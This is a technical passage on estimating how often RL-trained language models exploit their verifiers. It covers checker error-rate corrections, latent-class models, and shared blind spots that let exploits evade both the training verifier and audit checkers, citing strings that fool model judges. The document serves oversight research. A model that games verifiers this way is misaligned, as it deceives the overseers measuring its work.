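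With φ at 2% and f at 7%, the flag rate is now 7.4% instead of 8.8%. The auditor, who still believes s is 95%, will estimate φ at 0.4%, a fifth of its true value. Setting s to 100% also gives 0.4%, which is a valid lower bound but nearly useless. The auditor can't detect the error from the flag rate, because a clean run would give nearly the same figure.

Resemblance between V and R also distorts f, usually in the other direction, because V has already rejected many of the correct outputs whose notation R would reject. R might reject 7% of all correct outputs but only 2% of the correct ones that V accepted. An auditor who uses 7% for f will subtract too much and get an estimate that is too low or even negative.

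The labelled set should therefore consist of accepted outputs from the same run, from as many different problems as possible. Its share of wrong outputs can differ from the run's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased in that case, provided that R's error rates are the same in both sets. Their simulation fixed the true accuracy of the test data at 50% and varied that of the labelled data from 25% to 75%, and the corrected estimate stayed close to the true value. The auditor can therefore add wrong outputs to the labelled set to get a better estimate of s.

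But those wrong outputs have to come from a source that does not depend on R's verdict, such as a random sample of accepted outputs. If only the outputs that R flagged were labelled, the labelled set would include none of the wrong outputs that R missed, and the estimate of s would be 100% however many R had missed.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The flag rate comes from a sample, and so do s and f. If n is the effective number of audited outputs, w the number of labelled wrong outputs and m the number of labelled correct ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

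Var(φ) = [d(1 − d)/n + φ²s(1 − s)/w + (1 − φ)²f(1 − f)/m] / (s − f)²

The formula assumes the labelled set is independent of the audited sample. The three terms in the square brackets come from d, s and f, in that order. The table shows how many percentage points of standard error each term adds in the running example.

| Source of error | Data | Standard error from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
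| Flag rate, ignoring clustering | 8,000 rollouts | 0.36 |
| Flag rate, allowing for clustering | The same rollouts, worth about 1,700 | 0.78 |
| Flag sensitivity | 40 labelled wrong outputs | 0.08 |
| False-flag rate | 200 labelled correct outputs | 2.0 |
| False-flag rate | 3,200 labelled correct outputs | 0.5 |

With 200 labelled correct outputs, the uncertainty in f alone is as large as φ. Reducing it requires more labels, because running R on more rollouts does not affect it. The standard error in f is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so cutting it to a quarter takes sixteen times as many. At 3,200 labels, the flag rate becomes the larger source of error, and the auditor should then add more problems to the sample. The total standard error is about 2.2 points with 200 labels and 0.9 with 3,200.

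A few labels can decide the corrected rate, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 people known not to have HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been about −1%.

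The denominator, (s − f)², matters little in the running example because R separates wrong outputs from correct ones well. It matters much more for a checker that misses what V misses. If s is 25% and f is 7%, the same 200 labels leave a standard error of almost 10 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, where they used model judges to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Their equivalent of s − f was between 0.14 and 0.46, and their corrected 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide. They also prove that prediction-powered inference, another way of combining human labels with a judge's verdicts, has a lower variance than this correction.

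One could instead estimate φ directly from the labels. If the 3,200 correct outputs came from a random draw of accepted outputs, the same draw would contain about 65 wrong ones. Counting them would estimate φ with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the corrected flag rate. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge does better than human labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. With φ at 2% and s at 95%, the condition requires f to be below about 1.7%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

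When exploits are rare, the correction is therefore a bad use of new labels on randomly sampled outputs unless R hardly ever flags a correct output. It is mainly useful when labels already exist, for example from an earlier checkpoint of the same run, as long as R's error rates have not changed since.

### Putting an interval around it

The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable when φ is small, because the counts behind it are small and their distribution is lopsided. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that Lang and Reiczigel developed for disease surveys. With z = 1.96, it works as follows:

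1. Pull each observed rate slightly towards one half: d′ = (flags + z²/2) / (n + z²), s′ = (flagged wrong outputs + 1) / (w + 2) and f′ = (flagged correct outputs + 1) / (m + 2).
2. Compute φ′ = (d′ − f′) / (s′ − f′).
3. Shift the centre of the interval to φ′ + 2z² × [φ′s′(1 − s′)/(w + 2) − (1 − φ′)f′(1 − f′)/(m + 2)].
4. Compute the variance from the formula above, using the adjusted rates and the enlarged sample sizes (n + z², w + 2 and m + 2). Add and subtract z times its square root.
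5. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

Suppose R flags 38 of 40 outputs labelled wrong, 14 of 200 labelled correct, and the equivalent of 149 out of 1,700 independent outputs. The adjusted estimate is 1.7%, and the centre moves to 1.4%. The interval runs from −3.0% to 5.9%, which the last step cuts to 0–5.9%. This result is consistent both with a clean run and with one in which more than one reward in twenty goes to a wrong answer. If R instead flags 224 of 3,200 outputs labelled correct (the same 7%), the interval narrows to 0.3–4.0%.

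Putting the effective sample size into the formula is an approximation, since Lee and colleagues assume independent outputs. Weighted samples also need a different variance estimator. Edwards and colleagues switched to the empirical sandwich estimator after weighting their data to account for people who refused the test. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) derives consistent variance estimators for corrected rates standardized to a target population. An auditor can also use the cluster bootstrap, but has to resample the labelled set along with the audited outputs. Otherwise the interval will leave out the error in f, which is usually the largest part of the total error.

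The adjusted interval has done well in simulations. Lee and colleagues tested it with 1,000 test items, 200 labels and a fairly weak judge, and it contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every accuracy from 0% to 100%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) compared several intervals on about a million simulated surveys. The Lang–Reiczigel interval had coverage close to its nominal 95% or slightly above, while the older methods fell well short. However, the true rates in these surveys were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so very few of the surveys resembled an audit with φ at 2%.

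Tests at low rates give more reason for caution. In *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021) simulated an antibody survey with an estimated infection rate of 1.2%. The plain interval, nominally 95%, contained the true rate 90.4% of the time, and two bootstrap versions did so 89.5% of the time. A conservative method that combines separate intervals for the three rates produced intervals that always contained the true rate but were about 46% longer. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) found that only its exact method and one hybrid bootstrap performed satisfactorily at a rate of 0.4%.

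The cluster bootstrap may therefore give intervals that are too short when φ is very low, even though it handles the clustering correctly. DiCiccio and colleagues recommend test inversion instead. For each candidate value of φ, the auditor tests whether the observed counts would be surprising if that value were true, and the interval contains every value the test does not reject. Their approximate version came close to 95% coverage in realistic settings, and a more conservative version guarantees it. Both assume independent observations, so they work best with one accepted output per problem, although unequal weights would still need separate treatment.

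The survey that DiCiccio and colleagues simulated is an example of researchers handling this uncertainty badly. In April 2020, the study found 50 positive antibody tests among about 3,300 people in Santa Clara County, California, a raw rate of 1.5%. After adjusting for demographics, it reported that 2.5–4.2% of the county had been infected. The estimate of the test's false-positive rate came from only 401 known negative samples, 2 of which had tested positive. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the raw counts, included the uncertainty in both error rates, and got a 95% interval of 0–1.8% for the infection rate.

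Gelman and Carpenter then used the study's later data, which included 13 separate measurements of the false-positive rate and 3 of sensitivity. When they let the error rates differ between measurements, the upper end of the interval rose to 16%, because three measurements are too few to show much about how sensitivity varies. It fell back to 2.1% only when they assumed the variation was modest. An auditor who takes s and f from several published benchmarks has the same problem, and pooling the benchmarks would hide it.

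### Negative estimates

If the flag rate is below the assumed f, the formula gives a negative estimate of φ. This can happen by chance even when every assumption holds. In the running example with 200 labelled correct outputs, the standard error of 2.2 points is larger than φ, so roughly one audit in six would give a negative estimate. With 3,200 labels, fewer than one in fifty would.

It can also mean that f is wrong for these outputs. As long as R flags wrong outputs at least as often as correct ones, the true flag rate cannot be lower than the true f. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applies this to mass testing in Slovakia, treating every positive result as potentially false to get an upper limit on the test's false-positive rate. An auditor can use R's flags in the same way to check an f that came from elsewhere.

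To tell chance from a wrong f, the auditor can compare the gap between the two rates with its standard error, √[d(1 − d)/n + f(1 − f)/m]. In the earlier case, V had already removed most of the awkward notation, so the true f is 2% but the auditor uses 7%. The flag rate d would be about 3.9%, and the estimate of φ would be −3.6%. If the 7% came from m = 3,200 labels and the audited sample has an effective size of n = 1,700 outputs, the gap is nearly five standard errors, and the auditor should discard that f. If it came from 200 labels, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors, which is suspicious but could be chance. Flor and colleagues advise against correcting in such cases until the error rates are clarified, which here means labelling more accepted outputs from the run.

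If the gap is small enough to be chance, the auditor should report the interval, cut off at zero, and emphasize its upper end. Reporting "0%" alone would suggest that the audit had ruled out exploits. The auditor should also keep the untruncated estimate in the log, because rounding negative values up to zero biases any later average upward. If φ were zero and the standard error 2 points, the truncated estimates would average about 0.8%, and a clean run would appear to have a low but persistent exploit rate.

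A Bayesian model avoids impossible values. Gelman and Carpenter give φ, s and f each a prior distribution between 0 and 1, and update all three together on the flag count and the labelled counts. In simulations by Flor and colleagues, this performed about as well as the standard correction overall, and better when the standard correction went negative. But the estimate of φ is always above zero, even for a run with no wrong accepted outputs, so a positive estimate is not evidence of exploitation. With few labels, the choice of prior can also change the estimate, and the auditor should report how much it changes under another reasonable prior.

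## Estimating error rates from several checkers without labels

Correcting a single checker's flag rate requires s and f, and when exploits are rare, an auditor may need thousands of human labels to measure f well enough. Auditors can estimate these rates without labels by running several reference checkers on the same accepted outputs. When two checkers with unrelated weaknesses both flag an output, it is probably wrong, and a checker that often flags alone is probably making mistakes. A latent-class model formalizes this reasoning by treating whether each output is correct as unobserved and finding the values of φ, s and f that best explain how often each pattern of verdicts occurs.

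This approach assumes conditional independence. Among the wrong outputs, knowing one checker's verdict must not help predict another's, and the same must hold among the correct ones. Checkers that share an answer key or a parser can easily violate this assumption, and more data doesn't remove the resulting bias.

### Counting equations

One checker gives one number, its flag rate, for three unknowns: φ, s and f. Each extra checker adds two unknowns but doubles the number of possible verdict patterns. With R checkers there are 2^R patterns, and because their shares add up to 100%, 2^R − 1 of them are free to vary. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare this number with the 2R + 1 unknowns:

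| Checkers | Free pattern frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

A single set of outputs therefore needs at least three checkers. With only three, the auditor has no spare frequencies for testing how well the model fits, because seven unknowns can usually fit seven frequencies exactly. A fourth checker leaves six spare frequencies for that test.

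V doesn't count as one of the three checkers, because it accepted every output in the sample. An auditor with only two reference checkers could sample from all outputs, including those V rejected, and use V as the third. This has the advantages that it estimates α directly and that wrong outputs are much more common among all outputs than among accepted ones. But it assumes that each reference checker catches wrong outputs at the same rate whether V accepted or rejected them. As shown earlier, this assumption can be badly wrong if R and V share a numeric tolerance.

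### Solving a three-checker case by hand

Suppose 10% of 100,000 accepted outputs are wrong. Checker A has an s of 90% and an f of 5%, B has 80% and 10%, and C has 70% and 2%. If their errors are conditionally independent, the patterns occur this often:

| Checkers that flag | Outputs | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5,049 | 5,040 |
| A and B | 2,601 | 2,160 |
| A and C | 1,341 | 1,260 |
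| B and C | 731 | 560 |
| A only | 4,509 | 540 |
| B only | 8,619 | 240 |
| C only | 1,679 | 140 |
| None | 75,471 | 60 |

The auditor sees only the middle column and has to recover the rest.

The flag rates are 13.5% for A, 17.0% for B and 8.8% for C. The covariance of each pair is the share of outputs that both checkers flag minus the product of their flag rates. A and B both flag 7.65% of outputs, so their covariance is 0.0765 − 0.135 × 0.17 = 0.0536. The covariance is 0.0520 for A and C, and 0.0428 for B and C.

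Independent errors contribute nothing to these covariances. The checkers agree more often than chance only because each flags wrong outputs more often than correct ones. A checker's flag rate is f + φ(s − f), so its chance of flagging a wrong output is above that average by (1 − φ)(s − f), and its chance of flagging a correct one is below it by φ(s − f). Multiplying the deviations of two checkers and averaging over wrong and correct outputs gives

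covariance = φ(1 − φ)(s − f)(s′ − f′)

For A and B, this is 0.09 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.0536, as observed.

The covariances are enough to rank the checkers by the gap between s and f. A's covariance with B is larger than its covariance with C, so B has a larger gap than C. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) extends this ranking to any number of classifiers. But three covariances cannot determine four unknowns (three gaps and φ), so the auditor needs one more equation.

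The third joint moment, T, provides it. T is the average product of all three checkers' deviations from their flag rates. The auditor can compute it as

T = P(ABC) − d_A P(BC) − d_B P(AC) − d_C P(AB) + 2 d_A d_B d_C

where d is a flag rate and P(BC), for example, is the share of outputs that both B and C flag, whatever A does. Here T is 0.0291. Averaging the deviations as before, but for three checkers, gives

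T = φ(1 − φ)(1 − 2φ) × (the product of the three gaps)

The extra factor, 1 − 2φ, makes it possible to separate φ from the gaps. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use it to recover the class balance and then every classifier's error rates. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, gives a closed form for three judges:

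φ = ½ × [1 − T / √(T² + 4 × the product of the three covariances)]

In the example, the square root is 0.0364, T divided by it is 0.8, and φ is 10%. Multiplying A's two covariances, dividing by the covariance of B and C and by φ(1 − φ), and taking the square root gives A's gap, 0.85. Then f is A's flag rate minus φ times the gap, or 13.5% − 8.5% = 5%, and s is f plus the gap, or 5% + 85% = 90%. The same steps give the rates for B and C.

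When there are more than three checkers, Jaffe and colleagues fit all the pairs and triples together by least squares. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (2018) uses the same two factors in φ for classifiers that rank items. This approach could suit judges that return a score.

A majority vote is simpler, but its estimate is accurate only if the wrong outputs it misses happen to be about as many as the correct ones it flags. In the example, two or more checkers flag 9.7% of outputs, which is close to the true rate because the vote misses 980 wrong outputs and flags 702 correct ones. With the same checkers and a φ of 2%, the vote would give 2.6%.

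Corrada-Emmanuel compared the two methods on 20,000 US census records, using three neural networks that predicted whether a person had a job. By his published counts, the rarer label applied to 10.0% of the records. The algebraic method estimated 8.9% and the majority vote 17.9%. However, he had trained the networks on separate records and features to keep their errors nearly independent, whereas an auditor has to work with whatever checkers exist. He had also tried about 100 ways of dividing the features. Corrada-Emmanuel treats an irrational square root in the formula as a warning that the errors were dependent, but chance correlations in a finite sample would usually make the root irrational even if the errors were independent.

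### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The closed form can fail on real samples. If chance makes one covariance negative, for example, the formula for the gaps requires the square root of a negative number. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard alternative, which they called a "slow but sure" way to the estimates. It alternates between guessing which outputs are wrong and estimating the error rates from those guesses:

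1. Give each output a starting probability of being wrong, for example 1 if most checkers flag it and 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate φ as the average of these probabilities. Estimate each checker's s as the total probability of the outputs it flags, divided by the total for all outputs. Estimate f in the same way from the probabilities of being correct.
3. Recompute each output's probability of being wrong. Multiply φ by the chance that a wrong output would get these verdicts, multiply 1 − φ by the chance that a correct one would, and divide the first product by the sum of the two.
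4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, for example, if A and C flag an output but B does not, the first product under the true rates is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.0126 and the second is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.0008, so the output has a 94% probability of being wrong. If only B flags it, the probability is 3%. These probabilities can also help a person choose which outputs to read first when looking for a new exploit.

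If a checker returns no verdict on an output, the auditor can leave that checker out of both products for that output. This carries the same risk as dropping missing verdicts when calculating a flag rate.

Scoring checkers against their own majority vote makes them look better than they are, because each checker helps decide the vote. In the example, this gives A, B and C starting sensitivities of 92%, 86% and 73%, all too high. Walter and Irwig found a larger difference when they applied the model to three experts' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 asbestos workers. Measured against the majority vote, the readers missed 14%, 25% and 16% of abnormal X-rays. The fitted model estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%.

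Jaffe and colleagues point out that the algorithm can also stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. The auditor should run it from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

But one wrong solution has the same likelihood as the right one. Swapping "wrong" and "correct" throughout the model changes φ to 90% in the example, A's s to 5% and its f to 90%. Every verdict pattern keeps the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish the two solutions. The usual remedy is to require s to be above f. Jaffe and colleagues require this for only more than half of the checkers, and Corrada-Emmanuel picks the solution in which the checkers are more accurate overall. An auditor who is sure that fewer than half of the accepted outputs are wrong could instead pick the solution with φ below 50%.

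### Adding priors

Gelman and Carpenter's Bayesian approach for a single test extends to several checkers, with a prior for φ and for every s and f. The documentation for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, suggests weak priors for the Dawid–Skene model. With two categories, its prior for a checker's accuracy is Beta(5, 1), which has a mean of 83%. Its prior for φ is Beta(3, 3), which puts 95% of the weight between about 15% and 85%. For the exploit rate in most runs, a prior such as Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5% and 95% of its weight below 15%, is more sensible.

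The priors can also enforce the constraint that s is above f. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) places one prior on a judge's total error, (1 − s) + f, that keeps it below 1, and another on how the total divides between its two parts. Capping each error at 50% would be simpler but would exclude some informative judges. For example, the smallest judge tested in the paper accepted 79% of wrong answers but still rejected wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones.

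A Bayesian model will return an answer even when there are too few checkers. Two checkers on one set of outputs give only three frequencies to estimate five unknowns, so the answer will depend on the priors no matter how many outputs are collected.

### When few outputs are wrong

Among 2,000 accepted outputs with a φ of 2%, only 40 are wrong, and every checker's s has to be estimated from those 40. About 20 of them would trigger all three checkers from the example, A, B and C. If each checker had an s of only 50%, about 5 would trigger all three.

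The table shows the approximate standard errors, in percentage points, that the three-checker formula gives for 2,000 independent outputs when φ is 2%. The last row shows what the standard error would be if a perfect grader labelled every output.

| | Standard error of φ | Standard error of each s |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, no labels | 0.5 | 9 to 12 |
| Three checkers with s = 50% and f = 5%, no labels | 1.5 | not computed |
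| A, B and C, every output labelled | 0.3 | 5 to 7 |

With good checkers, φ is estimated more precisely than any individual s. Its standard error is 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 points for the corrected flag rate with 3,200 labelled correct outputs. This comparison overstates the latent-class model's precision, because the 0.5 points is calculated as if conditional independence held exactly and there were no clustering. With a design effect of 2.1, for instance, 2,000 rollouts would give a standard error of about 0.7 points.

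Weak checkers are a serious problem at low φ. If φ is 2%, a standard error of 1.5 points is three-quarters of the rate. The estimates in the X-ray study were also imprecise. Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the workers had the abnormality, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and the standard errors of the readers' miss rates were 11 to 17 points.

A low φ also makes the estimates more sensitive to dependence between the checkers. The covariance of A and B falls from 0.054 to 0.012 when φ falls from 10% to 2%. If A and B both wrongly flagged the same additional 1% of correct outputs, their covariance would nearly double, and the model would wrongly treat the increase as evidence about wrong outputs.

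### Two checkers on two populations

An auditor with only two reference checkers can make up for the missing third by splitting the outputs into two populations. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that this works if φ differs between the populations while each checker's error rates stay the same. Each population supplies three free frequencies, giving six in total to solve for six unknowns: two values of φ, two of s and two of f.

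The solution uses the same covariances as before. Each checker's flag rate differs between the two populations by the difference in φ times the checker's gap, s − f. The two differences in flag rate and the two covariances give four equations for the two values of φ and the two gaps. The flag rates then give each f. As in the three-checker case, a swapped solution also fits. Hui and Walter exclude it by requiring s to be above f for the established test.

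They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections respectively. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by a laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these figures, but the confirmed cases and the sanatorium data came from the same earlier study, so the check was not fully independent.

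Those populations differed by 69 points, a contrast an auditor will rarely find. Suppose φ is 2% in one set of 5,000 accepted outputs and 4% in another. Checker A's flag rate would then differ between the sets by 1.7 points and checker B's by 1.4, with standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.7. The rest of the solution depends on these two small differences. If φ is the same in both sets, the method can't estimate it.

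Two checkpoints from the same run are convenient populations because exploitation should make φ grow between them, but the checkers may catch a newly learned exploit less often than older kinds of wrong answer. Suppose φ rises from 2% to 10%, and the extra 8 points come from an exploit that A catches only half the time. A's s then falls from 90% to 58%, while B's stays at 80%. The Hui–Walter formulas require each checker's error rates to be the same at both checkpoints, so here they return 3.7% and 11.6% instead of 2% and 10%. The estimate for the early checkpoint is nearly double the true value, even though nothing about that checkpoint is unusual. All six estimates look plausible and fit the data exactly, so the auditor can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

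Choosing checkpoints close together makes constant error rates more likely, but it also makes the two values of φ nearly equal. Splitting by answer form is worse, because a checker's errors often depend on the form, as Xin's human labels showed.

A more promising split divides the problems by how many of their eight rollouts V accepted, with the checkpoint and answer form held fixed. Wrong answers should make up a larger share of the accepted outputs on problems where V accepted only one or two rollouts. A rule-based checker's error rates probably change little between the groups if, for example, every answer is a small integer, but a model judge's error rates may change a lot, since judges tend to make more mistakes on hard problems.

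*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts the method to a stream of data. Two classifiers label each new item, and the program assigns the item to a population and updates a table of agreements and disagreements. After an initial period, the program recalculates all six rates after each new item. If the data have no natural populations, a clustering method called latent profile analysis creates them.

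Both properties cause problems in a training run. Clustering groups outputs with similar features, and those features may well affect how often a checker errs. The table also keeps every past item, so outputs from before an exploit appeared would dilute the ones that show it. Restarting the count at each checkpoint avoids this but leaves less data for each estimate. Slote and Lee also note that the formula sometimes has no real solution, in which case the online method returns no estimate.

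If s and f stay the same across checkpoints and s is above f, a higher flag rate always means a higher φ, so one checker is enough to rank checkpoints without estimating their φ. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove the equivalent result for judges that rank language models with two-level scores. When they varied the Bayesian priors to reflect doubts about the judges' quality, the rankings were stable on some benchmarks but not on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. An auditor should therefore be careful about inferring even the direction of a trend from judges alone.

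### Asking one judge several times

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same output, so an auditor might call it ten times and treat the calls as ten checkers. Every call has the same s and f, and only the number of flags matters. The simplest model assumes the calls are independent given whether the output is correct, so the number of flags follows one binomial distribution for wrong outputs and another for correct ones. Zhang and Martinez note that three calls are enough to identify φ, s and f in this model, as long as s is above f.

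However, the calls are far from independent, because a judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. Zhang and Martinez called seven open-weight models ten times on each of 250 answers from VerifyBench and its harder version, using three prompts. On the standard benchmark, the ten calls provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent calls. Further calls would add almost nothing, because under their statistical model the equivalent number of independent calls can never exceed two for these judges.

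The binomial model treats this consistency as accuracy. In the extreme case, a judge with an s of 95% and an f of 7% gives the same verdict to each output on all ten calls. When φ is 2%, it flags 8.8% of outputs ten times and the rest never. The binomial model fits these counts perfectly with an error-free judge and a φ of 8.8%, which is the uncorrected flag rate.

The benchmark results show the same bias. Zhang and Martinez fitted the model in 42 settings (seven judges, three prompts and two benchmarks). Compared with human labels, the model underestimated the judge's total error in all 42, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers the judge accepted never contained the value from the labels.

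Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each output its own chance of being flagged. These chances vary around s for wrong outputs and around f for correct ones, and one additional parameter, the correlation between calls, controls how widely. Estimating that correlation takes more calls:

- If the auditor already knows the correlation, three calls are enough.
- If not, the model needs at least four, but four can leave two valid solutions.
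- Five calls identify the model for almost all parameter values, unless the calls always agree, in which case no number is enough.

Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Four calls give four free frequencies for four unknowns, but Zhang and Martinez found two sets of rates that produce exactly the same frequencies with four calls and different ones with five. In the first set, 50% of the outputs are wrong, s is 85% and f is 10%. In the second, 75% are wrong, s is 62% and f is 5%.

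The beta-binomial model's 95% intervals did much better. On the standard benchmark, its intervals for the share of correct answers and for the share of wrong answers accepted both contained the value from the labels 90% of the time. But the intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they were not very informative. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, which is typical of the judges tested, the model still underestimated the total error by about 10 points, and doubling the calls from 10 to 20 did not help.

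How well the model recovers the share of correct answers depends mostly on the gap between s and f:

| s − f | Settings | Average error in the share of correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 |

Even the best judges had an average error larger than an exploit rate of 2%. These figures come from samples of 100 to 150 answers, of which about half or three-quarters were wrong, so they do not predict the error in an audit of thousands of accepted outputs. But they show that the method needs a judge with a large gap, and a small labelled sample can establish whether a judge has one.

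In seven of the settings, all of which involved judging the harder benchmark without the answer key, s was not above f. In these settings, the constraint that normally excludes the swapped solution forces the model towards it, and the model ranked correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. Restoring the key is the obvious fix when one exists. If the auditor can collect more verdicts per output, adding a different kind of checker will usually help more than calling the same judge again.

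## When the checkers share the same mistakes

Adding a different kind of checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. When every checker accepts the same wrong answers, a latent-class model counts those answers as correct, and this error can't be detected from the verdicts alone.

### Two runs with identical verdicts

Checkers A, B and C from the earlier example flag 90%, 80% and 70% of ordinary wrong outputs and 5%, 10% and 2% of correct ones. The table compares two training runs, with counts per 200,000 accepted outputs. In the ordinary run, 5% of accepted outputs are wrong and the checkers' errors are conditionally independent. In the blind-spot run, 10% are wrong, but half of the wrong outputs exploit a weakness that all three checkers share, so the checkers flag them only as often as they flag correct outputs.

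| Checkers that flag | Outputs, in either run | Wrong, ordinary run | Wrong, blind-spot run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5,059 | 5,040 | 5,041 |
| A and B | 3,091 | 2,160 | 2,209 |
| A and C | 1,431 | 1,260 | 1,269 |
| B and C | 921 | 560 | 579 |
| A only | 8,919 | 540 | 981 |
| B only | 17,929 | 240 | 1,171 |
| C only | 3,389 | 140 | 311 |
| None | 159,261 | 60 | 8,439 |

The auditor sees only the "Outputs" column, which is the same for both runs. In each run, 10,000 outputs are flagged like ordinary wrong answers, and the other 190,000 are flagged like correct answers. The three-checker formula therefore estimates φ at 5% and the sensitivities at 90%, 80% and 70% for both runs. In the blind-spot run, the true sensitivities are 47.5%, 45% and 36%.

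Collecting a hundred times as many outputs would only shrink the standard error around the 5% estimate. Adding a fourth checker with the same weakness wouldn't help either. It would supply the spare frequencies needed to test the fit, but the independent model with a φ of 5% would fit them perfectly.

Let φ be the true share of outputs that are wrong. If all the checkers treat a share b of those wrong outputs as they treat correct ones, the model's estimate is φ(1 − b). An estimate of 5% would therefore fit a φ of 50% if b were 90%. Shared errors on correct outputs raise the estimate. If φ is 2% and all the checkers treat correct answers making up another 1% of outputs as they treat wrong ones, the estimate will be 3%.

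In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove the general result that if the checkers' errors may depend on each other in any way, the verdicts are compatible with every φ from 0% to 100%. To see why, suppose each verdict pattern is as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. Then mixing the two groups in any proportion gives the frequencies that the auditor observed. Requiring wrong outputs to draw at least as many flags as correct ones doesn't rule this out, because equality satisfies the requirement.

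That extreme case requires worthless checkers, and few auditors would believe theirs are. The blind-spot run is more worrying because its checkers catch a good share of the wrong outputs. It differs from the ordinary run almost only in the last row. A person who read 200 unflagged outputs from each run would expect to find about 11 wrong answers in the blind-spot run and none in the ordinary one.

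### Why training favours shared blind spots

Training rewards the policy for outputs that V accepts, so errors that get past V become more common. Those errors also get past any reference checker with the same weakness. Training does not select for outputs on which only R is mistaken, so R's similarity to V matters more in an audit than its average accuracy.

Suppose that, early in a run, 200 of 10,000 accepted outputs are wrong, and 40 of those fall in a blind spot that the reference checkers share with V. The latent-class estimate is 1.6%, which is close to the true 2%. The policy then learns an exploit inside the blind spot, which makes 800 more of every 10,000 accepted outputs wrong. The true φ is now 10%, but the estimate is still 1.6%. Comparing the two checkpoints does not cancel the checkers' bias, because the bias has grown by as much as the exploit rate.

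Some direct evidence suggests that a trick that fools one model judge will fool others. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) showed language-model judges worthless answers, such as a lone semicolon or the words "Thought process:", next to the true reference answer. The judges' majority vote accepted these answers 44–67% of the time, depending on the string. Earlier researchers had selected the strings because they fool judges, so these rates don't predict what a policy would achieve. But a policy that found such a string while training against a model-based V would probably fool a panel of model judges too.

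The team can also cause this problem by adding R to the reward or by keeping whichever checkpoint R flags least. Either choice starts to select for policies that exploit R's weaknesses too. It's worth keeping at least one reference checker out of all training decisions.

### How much model judges overlap

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the overlap among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of three datasets where 100 people had labelled each item, and took the majority label as the truth.

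He converted r, the average correlation between two judges' errors, into a number of effective votes, using the formula for the effective sample size of clustered rollouts. On the main dataset, MNLI, r was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. The figures for the other two datasets were 2.35 and 2.48. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the MNLI figure above 1/r, or about 2.6.

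All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent errors. Unanimous acceptance is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks.

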